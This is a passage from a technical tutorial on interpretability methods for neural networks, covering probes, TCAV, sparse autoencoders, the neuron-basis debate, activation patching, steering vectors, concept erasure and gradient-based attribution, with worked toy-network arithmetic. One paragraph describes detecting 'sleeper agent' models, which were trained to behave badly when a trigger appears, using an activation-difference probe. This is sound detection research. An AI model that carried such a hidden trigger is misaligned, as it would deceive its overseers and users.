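In the two-unit network, the gradient of f with respect to (h1, h2) is (1, 2) for every input. With the probe's direction (1, −1), S is 1 − 2 = −1 on all four inputs, so the TCAV score is 0. With the difference of means (2, 0), S is 2 on all four, so the score is 1, which leads to the opposite conclusion. The score of 0 is correct, because f equals 3·x1 − x2 on these inputs and raising x2 therefore lowers the output.

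Random directions can also produce high or low scores, so Kim and colleagues repeated the procedure with many sets of random images and tested whether the concept's scores differed significantly from those of random directions. The score counts only the sign of each effect, so a tiny effect on every image gives the same score as a large one. Because S is a gradient, it can also miss a concept whose effect has levelled off, just as gradient saliency can miss an input feature.

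### What a probe can read and what the model uses

The main objection to probing is that a probe can read information the model never uses. Suppose the two-unit network had a third hidden unit, h3 = ReLU(x2), with an output weight of 0. A probe could read x2 from h3 perfectly, but changing h3 would never change the output. Barez and colleagues therefore treat a successful probe as evidence that information is present and as a source of hypotheses about what the model does with it. They also warn that a probe's failure to find a property does not show that the property is missing.

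A probe may also have learned the task by itself. John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks in 2019 to check for this. In a control task, each word gets a random label that it keeps throughout the dataset. The labels have no linguistic meaning, so a probe can only predict them by memorising which word has which label. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. One reason to prefer linear probes is that a large, flexible probe may do well on both tasks, in which case its success on the real task is weak evidence about the activations.

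Control tasks only partly answer the objection, because a probe on h3 could be highly selective even if the model ignores h3. To find out whether the model uses the information, we have to change the activations. Amnesic probing removes whatever the probe can read and measures how the model's behaviour changes. For the input (2, 1), the activations are (3, 1) and the output is 5. Removing the component along (1, −1) leaves (2, 2) and changes the output to 6, the same output the network gives for the input (2, 0). Removing h3 instead would leave the output at 5.

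Another test copies the part of the activation along the probe's direction from an input with the property to one without it. If the output shifts towards the property, the copied part was enough to affect behaviour. Neither test is conclusive in a large model. Barez and colleagues point out that erasure can leave some of the information behind or damage other concepts, so a change in behaviour may come from that damage, and a lack of change may mean the erasure was incomplete.

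For some purposes, it's enough that a model's activations contain the information. In a 2024 experiment described by Barez and colleagues, MacDiarmid and colleagues studied "sleeper agents", models deliberately trained to behave badly when a trigger appeared. They took the difference between the mean activations for prompts in which an assistant answered yes and prompts in which it answered no when asked whether it was doing something dangerous. Neither the trigger nor the bad behaviour appeared in these prompts. The resulting direction separated triggered inputs from ordinary ones with an AUROC above 99%, meaning that a random triggered input scored higher than a random ordinary one more than 99% of the time. MacDiarmid and colleagues suspected that the two kinds of input were so far apart that many directions would have separated them. If so, the direction would be useful for detecting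 triggered inputs in these models, but it wouldn't necessarily explain how the trigger causes the bad behaviour.

### Are concepts linear directions?

Probes, TCAV and many methods for changing behaviour all rely on the linear representation hypothesis. In a July 2024 post on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, Chris Olah divided it into two properties. The first is that composition is addition, so a text that is both informal and about feedback is represented by the sum of the two concept vectors. The second is that intensity is scaling, so a stronger instance of a concept is represented by a longer vector in the same direction.

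A concept can have these linear properties without being one-dimensional. For example, some models arrange the days of the week in a ring, which takes two dimensions but is still easy to read with a linear probe. Olah thought that most research in the field could adapt to multidimensional features, but would have to start over if the linear properties themselves didn't hold.

Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, produced counterexamples to both properties in ordinary language models. He used gradient descent to train steering vectors, which are added to the activations to change a model's behaviour. One vector induced four different behaviours when he changed its length without changing its direction. In a second experiment, two vectors each induced their own behaviour, but their sum induced an unrelated third one.

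Hewitt optimised these vectors to act this way, so we can't tell from the experiments how often a difference of means or a probe's direction would do the same. He anticipates this objection and rejects it, arguing that nobody has a good definition of a "natural" direction that would exclude his vectors. He accepts that some directions may be truly linear, so the weak form of the hypothesis could still be true. But a direction that works at one strength may do something else at another, so researchers should test it at the strengths and in the combinations they plan to use.

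### Sparse autoencoders

A probe can find only concepts that someone thought to label. A sparse autoencoder looks for directions without using labels, by learning to write each activation vector as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary.

The dictionary can have many more entries than the activation vector has dimensions. The reason is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that models store more features than they have dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. For example, two dimensions can hold three features in directions 120 degrees apart:

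d1 = (1, 0), d2 = (−0.5, 0.87), d3 = (−0.5, −0.87)

The autoencoder has two parts. The encoder turns an activation vector h into feature strengths z, and the decoder turns the strengths back into an approximation ĥ:

z = ReLU(W_enc·h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec·z + b_dec

Each column of W_dec is one feature's direction. Suppose both matrices use the three directions above and the biases are zero. If only the second feature is present, at strength 2, then h = (−1, 1.73). Its dot products with the three directions are −1, 2 and −1, the ReLU turns these into (0, 2, 0), and the decoder recovers h exactly. If the first two features are both present at strength 1, the encoder gives (0.5, 0.5, 0) and the reconstruction is only half as long as h. This dictionary therefore works well only if the features rarely occur together.

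Training minimises the following loss, averaged over a large set of activations:

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ·Σ|z_i|

The first term is the reconstruction loss. The second is the sparsity penalty, which pushes most strengths to zero, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. Developers normally fix the length of every decoder column at 1. Otherwise, training could shrink the penalty by halving every strength and doubling every column, without making the strengths any sparser.

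The penalty also makes the nonzero strengths too small. In the example with one feature at strength 2, setting λ to 0.2 gives a loss of (2 − z)² + 0.2·z, which is lowest at z = 1.9. Top-k autoencoders avoid this shrinkage by dropping the penalty and keeping only the k largest strengths. JumpReLU autoencoders learn a threshold for each feature and leave any strength above it unchanged.

The learned features come without labels. A researcher, or more often a language model, reads the texts on which a feature is most active and proposes a label, which then needs the same causal tests as a probe. Poupart's library TDHook classifies sparse autoencoders as weight-based methods, although they describe activations.

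### Features that split, disappear or change between runs

Barez and colleagues describe several ways learned dictionaries go wrong. One is splitting, where a feature in a small dictionary becomes several features in a larger one. A feature for "bank" might split usefully into "investment bank" and "river bank", but the split might also produce a feature that only detects the word "bank". Which concepts a researcher finds therefore depends partly on the size of the dictionary.

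Absorption is harder to notice. A feature for "starts with S" may not activate on the word "short" because a separate "short" feature already includes part of its direction. The sparsity penalty encourages this. Representing "short" with two perpendicular features, each at strength 1, adds a penalty of 2λ. A single feature that points between them needs a strength of only 1.41, so it adds 1.41λ. Anyone using the first feature as a detector would then miss some words, and the feature's label would not show the gap. A linear probe trained on the same concept can reveal the problem if it responds to words that don't activate the feature.

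Features can also duplicate one another or be dead, meaning they never activate. In a poorly tuned autoencoder, 10% to 50% of the dictionary may be dead.

Most troublingly, the dictionary depends on the random numbers used to start training. Barez and colleagues report that often fewer than half of the features stay the same between runs on the same data, and that frequent and clear features are more stable than rare ones. Several dictionaries can reconstruct the activations about equally well, so good reconstruction doesn't show that a dictionary contains the features the model uses.

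### The dispute over individual neurons

Learned dictionaries became popular because individual neurons looked like a poor alternative. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Anthropic, 2023) argued that many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to mixtures of seemingly unrelated inputs. The best-known example is a neuron in an image classifier that responded to cat faces and the fronts of cars. Other results from 2023 seemed to confirm this. In a small language model, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, and an automated project at OpenAI found that about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable.

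Nick Cammarata started that OpenAI project and helped publish the early evidence for superposition. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), he argued that the field, including himself, had misread the evidence. Neurons in many current language models can have large activations of either sign, and Cammarata counts each sign, or pole, separately. In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained.

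Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixture of concepts to neurons that come to detect related things during training. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The texts that activate this neuron most would look arbitrary to someone who had not seen these steps.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, reached a similar view at Anthropic by studying what neurons contribute to the output as well as what activates them. One neuron in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model activates on a prompt about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and on one about the author of the fourth Gospel, and in both cases it makes the token "John" more likely. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This result is narrower than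 Cammarata's 90%, because it concerns what a neuron contributes on one occasion and does not measure how many different situations activate it.

There is also evidence that short descriptions of neurons can help predict when they fire. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to describe neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. A second model used these descriptions to predict whether a neuron would fire in a passage, with 95% accuracy when the alternative was random text. Random text is an easy comparison, since a vague description of the topic might be enough. Tigges and colleagues also found that switching off the weakest 92.2% of activations in the model's experts raised its loss by only 2.9%.

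That figure matters because neurons are easiest to interpret when they fire strongly. Their weaker activations cover a wider range of inputs, so a researcher who includes them will find more polysemantic neurons. Cammarata acknowledges that the 90% estimate depends on this threshold and on what counts as a single function. Tigges and colleagues also accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

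In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the blogger inneratom-ai (2026) repeated the switching-off test on 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in loss. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number of them. Between the smallest and largest Gemma 3 models, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, while the number needed for each token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. This result is compatible with the claim that single neurons are understandable, but no person can read 286,000 labels for each token, so understanding neurons one by one falls far short of understanding the model.

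### What the dispute means for learned dictionaries

A transcoder is similar to a sparse autoencoder, but it learns to reproduce an MLP layer's output from the layer's input. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) examined 13 open transcoders and found that many features closely matched a single neuron in both input and output direction. These "neuron features" were a minority of each transcoder's features but accounted for around half of all feature activations in late layers.

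The neuron features were also much more reproducible than the others. In a transcoder with about 32,000 features, 94% of the neuron features (7,600 of 8,100) had a strong match in a second training run, compared with only about 9% of the other features. Many of the features that seem to be stable discoveries in these dictionaries may therefore be rediscovered neurons. This fits with *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which found that MLP neurons describe a model's computations as sparsely as autoencoder features do.

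Dictionaries still do better than neurons on very specific concepts. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested 1,500 two-word phrases and looked at the text that most strongly activated the best transcoder feature or neuron for each. That text contained the phrase in 75.6% of cases for the transcoder, but almost never for neurons. Transcoders may also have an advantage in early layers, where few of their features match neurons.

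The dispute is mostly about MLP neurons, and its conclusions don't necessarily apply to the residual stream. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects superposition in the residual stream but not in MLP neurons, partly because compression is more necessary in the stream and partly because superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. If this is right, the stream still requires dictionaries even where neurons suffice for the MLP layers.

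For MLP layers, researchers should now compare any learned dictionary with the neurons themselves, which need no extra training and don't change between autoencoder training runs. Where labelled examples exist, a probe may be better than either. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that selected neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

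## Changing activations: patching, steering and erasure

The two-unit network outputs 8 on input A and 4 on input B. If we run it on A but give h2 the value it has on B, the output falls to 4, so h2 accounts for the whole difference in output. This is called activation patching. Unlike a probe, it tests how the network uses an activation. Two related methods change activations without copying them from another run. Steering adds a vector to shift the model's behaviour in a chosen direction, and concept erasure removes the information a linear probe would use to detect a concept.

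### Activation patching step by step

1. Run the model on a source input and save the activation at one site, such as the output of one attention head.
2. Run the model on a destination input and record its output.
3. Run the destination input again, but replace the activation at that site with the saved value and let the later layers compute as usual.
4. Compare the outputs from steps 2 and 3.

To search a whole model, researchers repeat the last two steps for every site, or use gradients to estimate the results.

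In the example, B is the source and A is the destination. Patching h1 would change nothing because h1 is 4 on both inputs. Yet h1 supplies half of the output on A. Patching can identify only the sites that respond to the difference between the two inputs, so the results depend on which inputs are chosen.

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates this with the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model should complete with "Rome". Copying activations from "The Louvre is in" locates the parts of the model that deal with the landmark, while copying them from an Italian version of the prompt locates the parts that represent the language. Neither comparison would reveal a component that does the same thing in both prompts.

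Researchers usually pair a clean prompt, on which the model shows the behaviour, with a corrupted prompt, on which it doesn't. In early work on causal tracing of facts, researchers corrupted prompts by adding random noise to the embeddings of key words. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) compared this with swapping in similar words. In GPT-2 XL, the middle MLP layers' peak effect on factual recall was two to five times as high with noise as with swapped words.

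Zhang and Nanda also found signs that noise disrupts the model in unintended ways. Given a sentence like "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", certain heads in GPT-2 small normally put 0.58 of their attention on "Mary", the correct answer. With noise added, the same heads put 0.26 on one name and 0.21 on the other. Swapping the names instead preserved the normal pattern with the roles reversed, so Zhang and Nanda recommend swapping where possible.

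The patched site can be anything from the whole residual stream at one layer to a single neuron. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest starting with large sites and narrowing down. Path patching, the narrowest version, changes only what one component passes to one other.

To measure the effect, both papers favour the logit difference (LD), which is the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of a chosen wrong answer. When copying clean activations into a corrupted run, researchers often rescale it:

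effect = (LD_patched − LD_corrupted) / (LD_clean − LD_corrupted)

A value of 0 means the patch did nothing, and 1 means it fully restored the clean result. Measuring probability can miss components that work against the correct answer. In one of Zhang and Nanda's experiments, corruption had already cut the average probability of the correct name to 0.03, so restoring a harmful head could lower it by at most another 0.03. The test missed one of the two known harmful heads. With the logit difference, a patch that simply damages the model may lower the logit of the wrong answer, which looks like a partial recovery.

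### What restoring or breaking a behaviour shows

Copying a clean activation into a corrupted run tests whether it is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying a corrupted activation into a clean run tests whether the clean value is necessary to maintain it. In the two-unit network, h2 passes both tests. Copying its value from A into the run on B raises the output from 4 to 8, and copying its value from B into the run on A lowers the output from 8 to 4.

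The two tests can disagree when several components work together. For example, suppose two components, a and b, are both 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run. They might feed a unit that activates only when both are 1 (AND), or one that activates when at least one is 1 (OR).

| Unit | Clean a copied into the corrupted run | Corrupted a copied into the clean run |
|---|---|---|
| AND: ReLU(a + b − 1) | Stays at 0 | Falls from 1 to 0 |
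| OR: 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b) | Rises from 0 to 1 | Stays at 1 |

Patching one component at a time would miss both inputs to the AND unit if used only to restore the behaviour, and both inputs to the OR unit if used only to break it. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that transformers contain both arrangements. An attention head that relies on an earlier head resembles an AND, and two heads that can substitute for each other resemble an OR.

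A site can be sufficient to restore the right answer while being only part of the mechanism. In their made-up example, a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" in two steps. An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron then detects the combination. Restoring the neuron alone brings back the right answer because its clean value already reflects the head's output.

### Steering vectors

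Steering doesn't need a second run for each input. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) describes steering in three steps: choose a concept, compute a vector for it, and add the vector to the activations at chosen layers while the model generates text.

h′ = h + α·v

The vector v is often the difference between two mean activations. The number α sets the strength, and a negative α pushes the activations away from the concept. Researchers usually choose the layer and the strength by trying several and scoring the resulting text.

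In the two-unit network, adding 1 to h2 raises the output from 8 to 10 on A and from 4 to 6 on B. The shift is the same for every input, whether or not h2 was already active, so adding a fixed steering vector is equivalent to changing a bias.

Some researchers instead set a sparse autoencoder feature to a fixed strength. If the feature's direction is d and its current strength is z, the change is

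h′ = h + (α − z)·d

This shift does depend on the input. Setting h2 to 3 in the two-unit network adds 1 to h2 on A and 3 on B, so the output is 10 on both.

An instruction in the prompt also changes activations, but less evenly than a fixed vector does. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) compared a Llama model's activations with and without an instruction to be sycophantic. The instruction shifted the activations strongly at some tokens and barely at others. To imitate this pattern, Heyman and Vandeputte varied the steering strength from token to token by multiplying α by ReLU(w·h + b), with learned w and b.

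### Erasing a concept

The simplest way to erase a concept is to project it out, which means subtracting the part of the activation that lies along a unit vector u:

h′ = h − (u·h)·u

This often removes only part of the concept. For example, the earlier probe for "x2 is 1" was trained on four inputs and found the direction (1, −1).

| Concept | Original (h1, h2) | After projecting out (1, −1) | After LEACE |
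|---|---|---|---|
| Present | (3, 1) | (2, 2) | (2, 1) |
| Present | (5, 3) | (4, 4) | (4, 3) |
| Absent | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (2, 1) |
| Absent | (3, 3) | (3, 3) | (4, 3) |

After the projection, the original probe no longer works, but the two groups still have different averages, (3, 3) and (2, 2). A new probe that outputs "present" whenever h1 is above 1.5 gets three of the four right. Projecting out a second direction, (1, 1), would remove the rest of the concept along with everything else.

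LEACE (least-squares concept erasure), which Nora Belrose and colleagues introduced in 2023, avoids this. It relies on a theorem: no linear classifier can beat a constant guess, as measured by a standard training loss such as that of logistic regression, if and only if the groups have the same average activation. LEACE makes the averages equal with the smallest possible mean squared change to the activations. For a concept that is either present or absent, the formula is

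h′ = h − [w·(h − μ) / (w·v)]·v, with w = Σ⁻¹v

Here v is the difference of means, μ is the average of all activations and Σ is their covariance matrix. LEACE uses w to measure how much of the concept is present, then subtracts along v. In the example, v is (2, 0) and w points along (1, −1), the probe's direction. LEACE therefore uses both of the directions that differed when the task was to find the concept. It makes the two groups identical here while keeping the difference between small and large values of x1.

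LEACE guarantees only that the average activation is the same whether or not a concept is present. Suppose an activation is equally often 3 and −3 when the concept is present, and always 0 when it is absent. Both averages are 0, so LEACE changes nothing, but a later layer could detect the concept by using two ReLU units to compute the absolute value. Later layers may rebuild an erased concept from information that survived, so Belrose and colleagues also tested erasure at every layer.

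### Activations the model would not produce by itself

Patching, steering and erasure all assume that the rest of the network can process the changed activation normally. Suppose the inputs to the two-unit network are brightness values, which are never negative. Then h2 can never exceed h1, because x1 − x2 is never larger than x1 + x2. Setting h1 to 0 on input A leaves h2 at 2, a combination no real input could produce.

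This is harmless in the original network, where the output layer adds up its inputs. But a network could also have an extra unit, ReLU(h2 − h1), with an output weight of 10. The unit would be zero on every real image, so it would play no part in how the network handles them. Setting h1 to 0 on A would still activate it and add 20 to the output.

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that many intervention methods often push activations outside a model's natural range, and called the cases that distort conclusions "pernicious". It mentions patching experiments that multiplied feature values by as much as 15. Setting activations to zero carries a similar risk. The documentation of *reward-lens* (2026), a library for interpreting the models that score chatbot answers during training, describes the resulting activations as outside the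 normal distribution by construction.

Researchers can check how unusual a change to activations is by comparing it with natural variation between inputs. In experiments on the language model Gemma 3, *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) found that patching, steering and added noise left activations at 0.91 to 1.10 times their original length, while natural differences between inputs gave ratios of 0.90 to 1.11. Changes at the next token were about as unusual but had a very different effect on the confidence the model expressed, so general disruption is unlikely to explain that result.

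Patching only one direction within a site creates a subtler problem, because the patch can change the output through a unit that is normally inactive. The earlier unit h3 = ReLU(x2) has an output weight of 0. Suppose we add a unit h4 that is always 0 but has an output weight of 1. On A, (h3, h4) is (1, 0), and on B it is (3, 0). Copying B's component along the direction (1, 1) into the run on A gives (2, 1) and raises the output from 8 to 9. The direction appears to matter, even though h3 never affects the output and h4 never varies without the patch. Copying both units in full would have left the output at 8. According to *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026), Makelov and colleagues showed that patching can succeed through a dormant pathway of this kind, while Wu and colleagues disputed how common the problem is in practice.

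These methods also assume that researchers can change one site independently of the others, but models sometimes compensate for the change. Heimersheim and Nanda describe backup heads that become active when researchers disable another head. In one study they cite, the backup heads made up for about 70% of the lost effect, so the disabled head appeared less than a third as important as it was.

Patching several layers together can also have a larger effect than patching them separately. When Zhang and Nanda restored 3, 5 and 10 neighbouring MLP layers at once, the peak effects were respectively 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times the sum of the effects of restoring each layer separately. A patching score therefore depends partly on what the experimenter does with the other layers.

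### Does steering recreate the model's own state?

A steering vector made from a model's own activations might work by putting the model into the state it would naturally reach when doing a task. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) tests this idea.

They first looked for an edit that changed a state. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to follow a sequence of moves and write down the state after each one. Then they changed the model's internal record of one part of the state without changing the written text. If the model used the edited record, it should apply the next move to the new state. It did so 80% of the time in one version of the task and 91% in another, compared with about 2% for random edits of the same kind. When they changed the next move, the answer changed accordingly, so the edit had supplied a state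 rather than a fixed answer.

Next they tested function vectors, which are steering vectors made by averaging the outputs of selected attention heads while a model performs a task from examples. A Qwen model had to put verbs into the past tense, and a Llama model had to translate English into Spanish. The correct prompts matched each example with its answer, while the shuffled prompts used the same words but mismatched the answers, which hid the task. The researchers then tried to restore the right answer on 64 new shuffled prompts per model.

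As a reference, they replaced the last token's activations at the chosen layer and all later ones with their values from the correct prompt, which produced the right answer every time. They measured how much each other change increased the log-probability margin between the right answer and an alternative, as a fraction of the increase from this replacement.

| Change to the run on the shuffled prompt | Qwen | Llama |
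|---|---|---|
| Correct activation at the chosen layer and all later layers | 1 | 1 |
| Correct activation at the chosen layer only | 0.014 | −0.015 |
| Steering vector scaled to the natural change | 0.007 | 0.017 |
| Steering vector at its usual strength | 0.544 | 0.824 |

Copying the natural activation at one layer achieved less than 2% of the reference gain. The steering vectors worked much better, but they were 77 times as long as the typical natural change in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama, so they were not restoring the activation that the model normally has at that point.

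The vector's length alone doesn't explain the effect either. In Llama, other vectors of the same length scored between −0.316 and 0.085, so direction mattered. In Qwen, three related vectors scored between 0.612 and 0.665, higher than the vector made for the task, while a random vector scored 0.175.

Shih and colleagues chose one task and one layer per model because steering worked well there, so the results don't show how common this is. The one-layer test also left the shuffled examples at the earlier tokens, where later layers could still attend to them. The natural state may be spread over several tokens or layers, in which case replacing one activation would fail even if the model used that state. The experiment does rule out the simplest explanation, that a successful steering vector must reproduce the natural activation where researchers add it.

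### Steering compared with prompting and fine-tuning

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared steering with prompting and fine-tuning on 500 concepts, using Gemma 2 models with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters. A language model gave each answer three scores from 0 to 2, for use of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The overall score is their harmonic mean, so it is zero if any of the three is zero. A separate test used AUROC to measure how well each method detected concepts in text.

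| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT, a trained change to activations | Not tested | 0.741 |
| Full fine-tuning (2B model only) | Not tested | 0.676 |
| LoRA, a small trained change to weights | Not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a vector trained for both tests | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.695 | 0.165 |
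| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Linear probes were among the best methods for detection but among the worst for steering. Prompting led by more on the 9-billion-parameter model than on the smaller one, so there is no reason here to expect simple steering vectors to catch up as models grow.

The low score for sparse autoencoders was partly due to poor labels. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) used labelled posts from online forums to match features to concepts, and chose a separate steering strength for each feature. The features they selected came close to LoRA's score but scored lower than prompting. Jørgensen and Hansen note that prompting has an advantage because developers train these models to follow instructions.

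Averages also hide differences between inputs. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Tan and colleagues in which the same vector worked on some inputs, failed on others and sometimes had the opposite effect. Steering tends to be more reliable when the differences between individual pairs of examples point in similar directions, according to *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026). But even identical differences can give a misleading direction. In the four-input example, subtracting (1, 1) from (3, 1) and (3, 3) from (5, 3) gives (2, 0) both times, which misrepresents the effect of x2.

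Newer methods have narrowed the gap with prompting. Heyman and Vandeputte report that their token-by-token method compares favourably with prompting on AxBench. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested 23 methods, including a version of Heyman and Vandeputte's called A-PSR, on the same two Gemma models. They also measured side effects on knowledge, mathematics, bias, truthfulness and resistance to jailbreaks. None of the activation steering methods made the models express the target concept more strongly than prompting did without also causing more side effects overall.

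Their results for the smaller model show the trade-off. All the figures are changes from the unsteered model, on scales from 0 to 2.

| Method | Gain in concept use | Loss of relevance, English | Loss of relevance, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.957 | 0.111 | 0.197 |
| A-PSR | 1.312 | 0.484 | 0.585 |
| Difference of means | 0.314 | 0.265 | 0.606 |

A-PSR made the concept more prominent than prompting did, but its answers were less relevant to the question. The difference of means did worse than prompting on every measure in the table, and its loss of relevance more than doubled when the prompts were in Chinese, Korean, Italian or Spanish. For someone who only wants to change what a model writes, prompting is the better first choice. Steering is more useful when the strength must be adjustable or when the aim is to test what a direction in the activations does.

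## Attribution to internal components: estimating interventions from gradients

Activation patching needs a separate forward pass for every component it tests, which is impractical for large models. For one prompt of 1,024 tokens, the 70-billion-parameter language model Chinchilla has 2.7 billion neuron activations to patch (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, *AtP\**, 2024). Attribution patching uses gradients to estimate the effects of all these patches at once. It works like gradient times input, but scores components inside the network, such as attention heads, neurons or learned features.

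### The linear estimate

Suppose we want to copy a component's activation from a source run into a destination run. Let n be the activation and L the output measure, such as the logit difference. If the change in n is small, a first-order Taylor expansion predicts the new output from the gradient in the destination run:

L(n_source) ≈ L(n_dest) + (n_source − n_dest) · ∂L/∂n

The estimated effect of the patch is the difference between the two outputs:

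effect ≈ (n_source − n_dest) · ∂L/∂n

To compute the estimate, a researcher runs the model on both inputs and saves every activation, then runs one backward pass from L in the destination run to get every gradient. A backward pass takes about as much compute as two forward passes, so the whole procedure takes about as much as four forward passes, however many components there are. Nanda's *Attribution Patching* gives the example of GPT-2 XL on a 100-token prompt. Patching each of its 1,200 heads at each position would take 120,000 forward passes, so the estimate is about 30,000 times faster.

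In the two-unit network, the accuracy of the estimate depends on whether we patch the second hidden unit before or after its ReLU.

| Patched value | Source and destination | Change in value | Gradient | Estimated effect | True effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| h2, after the ReLU | B into A | 2 to 0 | 2 | −4 | −4 |
| x1 − x2, before the ReLU | B into A | 2 to −2 | 2 | −8 | −4 |
| h2, after the ReLU | A into B | 0 to 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
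| x1 − x2, before the ReLU | A into B | −2 to 2 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

After the ReLU, the estimate is exact because the output depends linearly on h2. Before the ReLU, the estimate is twice the true effect because it is calculated as if the output kept falling when x1 − x2 drops below zero. When patching in the other direction, the unit starts switched off, so the gradient before the ReLU is zero and the estimate misses the effect completely. Real patching gives the same result on either side of the ReLU. Kramár and colleagues therefore score neurons by their values after the activation function.

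As with removing inputs, the effects of single patches may not add up. Attribution patching correctly predicts that copying x1 from B into the run on A lowers the output by 6 and that copying x2 lowers it by 2. But copying both lowers it by only 4, rather than 8.

### Components that the estimate misses

Researchers can run activation patching on the highest-scoring components, which will reveal any that attribution patching overrated. A component that wrongly scores near zero is a bigger problem, because nobody will check it. Kramár and colleagues found two common causes of these false negatives.

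One is saturation, as in the last row of the table. In transformers it mainly affects attention, because the softmax is nearly flat when a head puts almost all its attention on one token. Suppose a head attends to two tokens and the first scores 8 points higher, which gives it 0.9997 of the attention. If a patch to the first token's key makes it score 8 points lower instead, its share falls by 0.999, but the gradient estimate is a fall of only 0.005.

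Recomputing the attention weights with the patched query or key, and using gradients only for the rest of the network, fixes this problem. Doing so for all queries and keys together takes less compute than two extra forward passes.

The other cause is cancellation between a component's direct effect on the output and its effect through later layers. Suppose the direct effect is 10 and the effect through one later layer is −8, for a total of 2. If the gradient overestimates the indirect effect as −10, the total estimate is 0. Kramár and colleagues' solution, GradDrop, repeats the backward pass once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer each time, and averages the absolute values of the estimates. In this example, blocking the later layer gives an estimate of 10, so the component's score is no longer zero.

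AtP\* combines the attention repair with GradDrop. Kramár and colleagues tested it on Pythia language models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. They counted how many forward passes each method needed to find and verify the components with the largest true effects. Plain attribution patching beat every alternative that didn't use gradients, including patching components in blocks or random subsets. AtP\* also found important components that the plain version ranked far too low. In their example with attention components, most of the improvement came from recomputing the attention weights. GradDrop helped less when they averaged over many prompt pairs, because cancellation tends to depend on the prompt.

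This test measured whether the methods ranked components in a useful order, not how close the estimated effects were to the true ones. AtP\* scores are therefore better for choosing what to patch than for reporting how much a component matters.

### Averaging gradients along a path

Integrated gradients is a more general fix for saturation, because it averages the gradient over the whole change. In the two-unit network, as x1 − x2 moves from 2 to −2, the gradient is 2 for half the distance and 0 for the other half. The average is 1, and multiplying it by the change of −4 gives the true effect, −4. In the opposite direction, the average is the same and the estimate is 4, which is also correct.

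For a single component, this method is exact if it uses enough steps, because adding up the rate of change along the path gives the total change. But following a separate path for each component would take more compute than patching it. Practical versions move many components together so that they can share passes, which makes the individual scores estimates again.

Researchers often use these methods to find a circuit, the part of a network responsible for a particular behaviour, by scoring the connections between components, called edges. Edge attribution patching scores an edge by multiplying the change in the earlier component's output by the gradient at the later component's input. In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy found that removing the lowest-scoring edges worked better than existing automated methods, including ACDC, which tests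 edges by removing them and needs a forward pass for each.

Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe two extensions. EAP-IG averages the gradient over several points on a straight line between the two runs. EAP-GP instead uses a path that follows the model's own gradients. This can help where the straight line crosses flat regions, but it takes about twice as much computation for the same number of steps. They recommend EAP-IG as the default in their software library.

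### Relevance patching

Relevance patching, or RelP, keeps the cost of attribution patching but replaces the gradient with a coefficient from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). If LRP gives a component with activation n the relevance R = n · ρ, then

RelP score = (n_source − n_dest) · ρ

*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) uses LRP rules that treat some parts of the network as constants during the backward pass. For layer normalisation, the rules hold the scale factor constant. For a smooth activation function such as GELU, where GELU(x) = x · Φ(x) and Φ rises from 0 to 1, they hold Φ(x) constant.

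At x = −0.75, GELU is near its lowest point, so its gradient is almost zero. RelP uses Φ(−0.75), which is 0.227.

| Patch from x = −0.75 | True change in GELU | Gradient estimate | RelP estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| To x = 0 | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.17 |
| To x = 2 | 2.12 | 0.00 | 0.62 |

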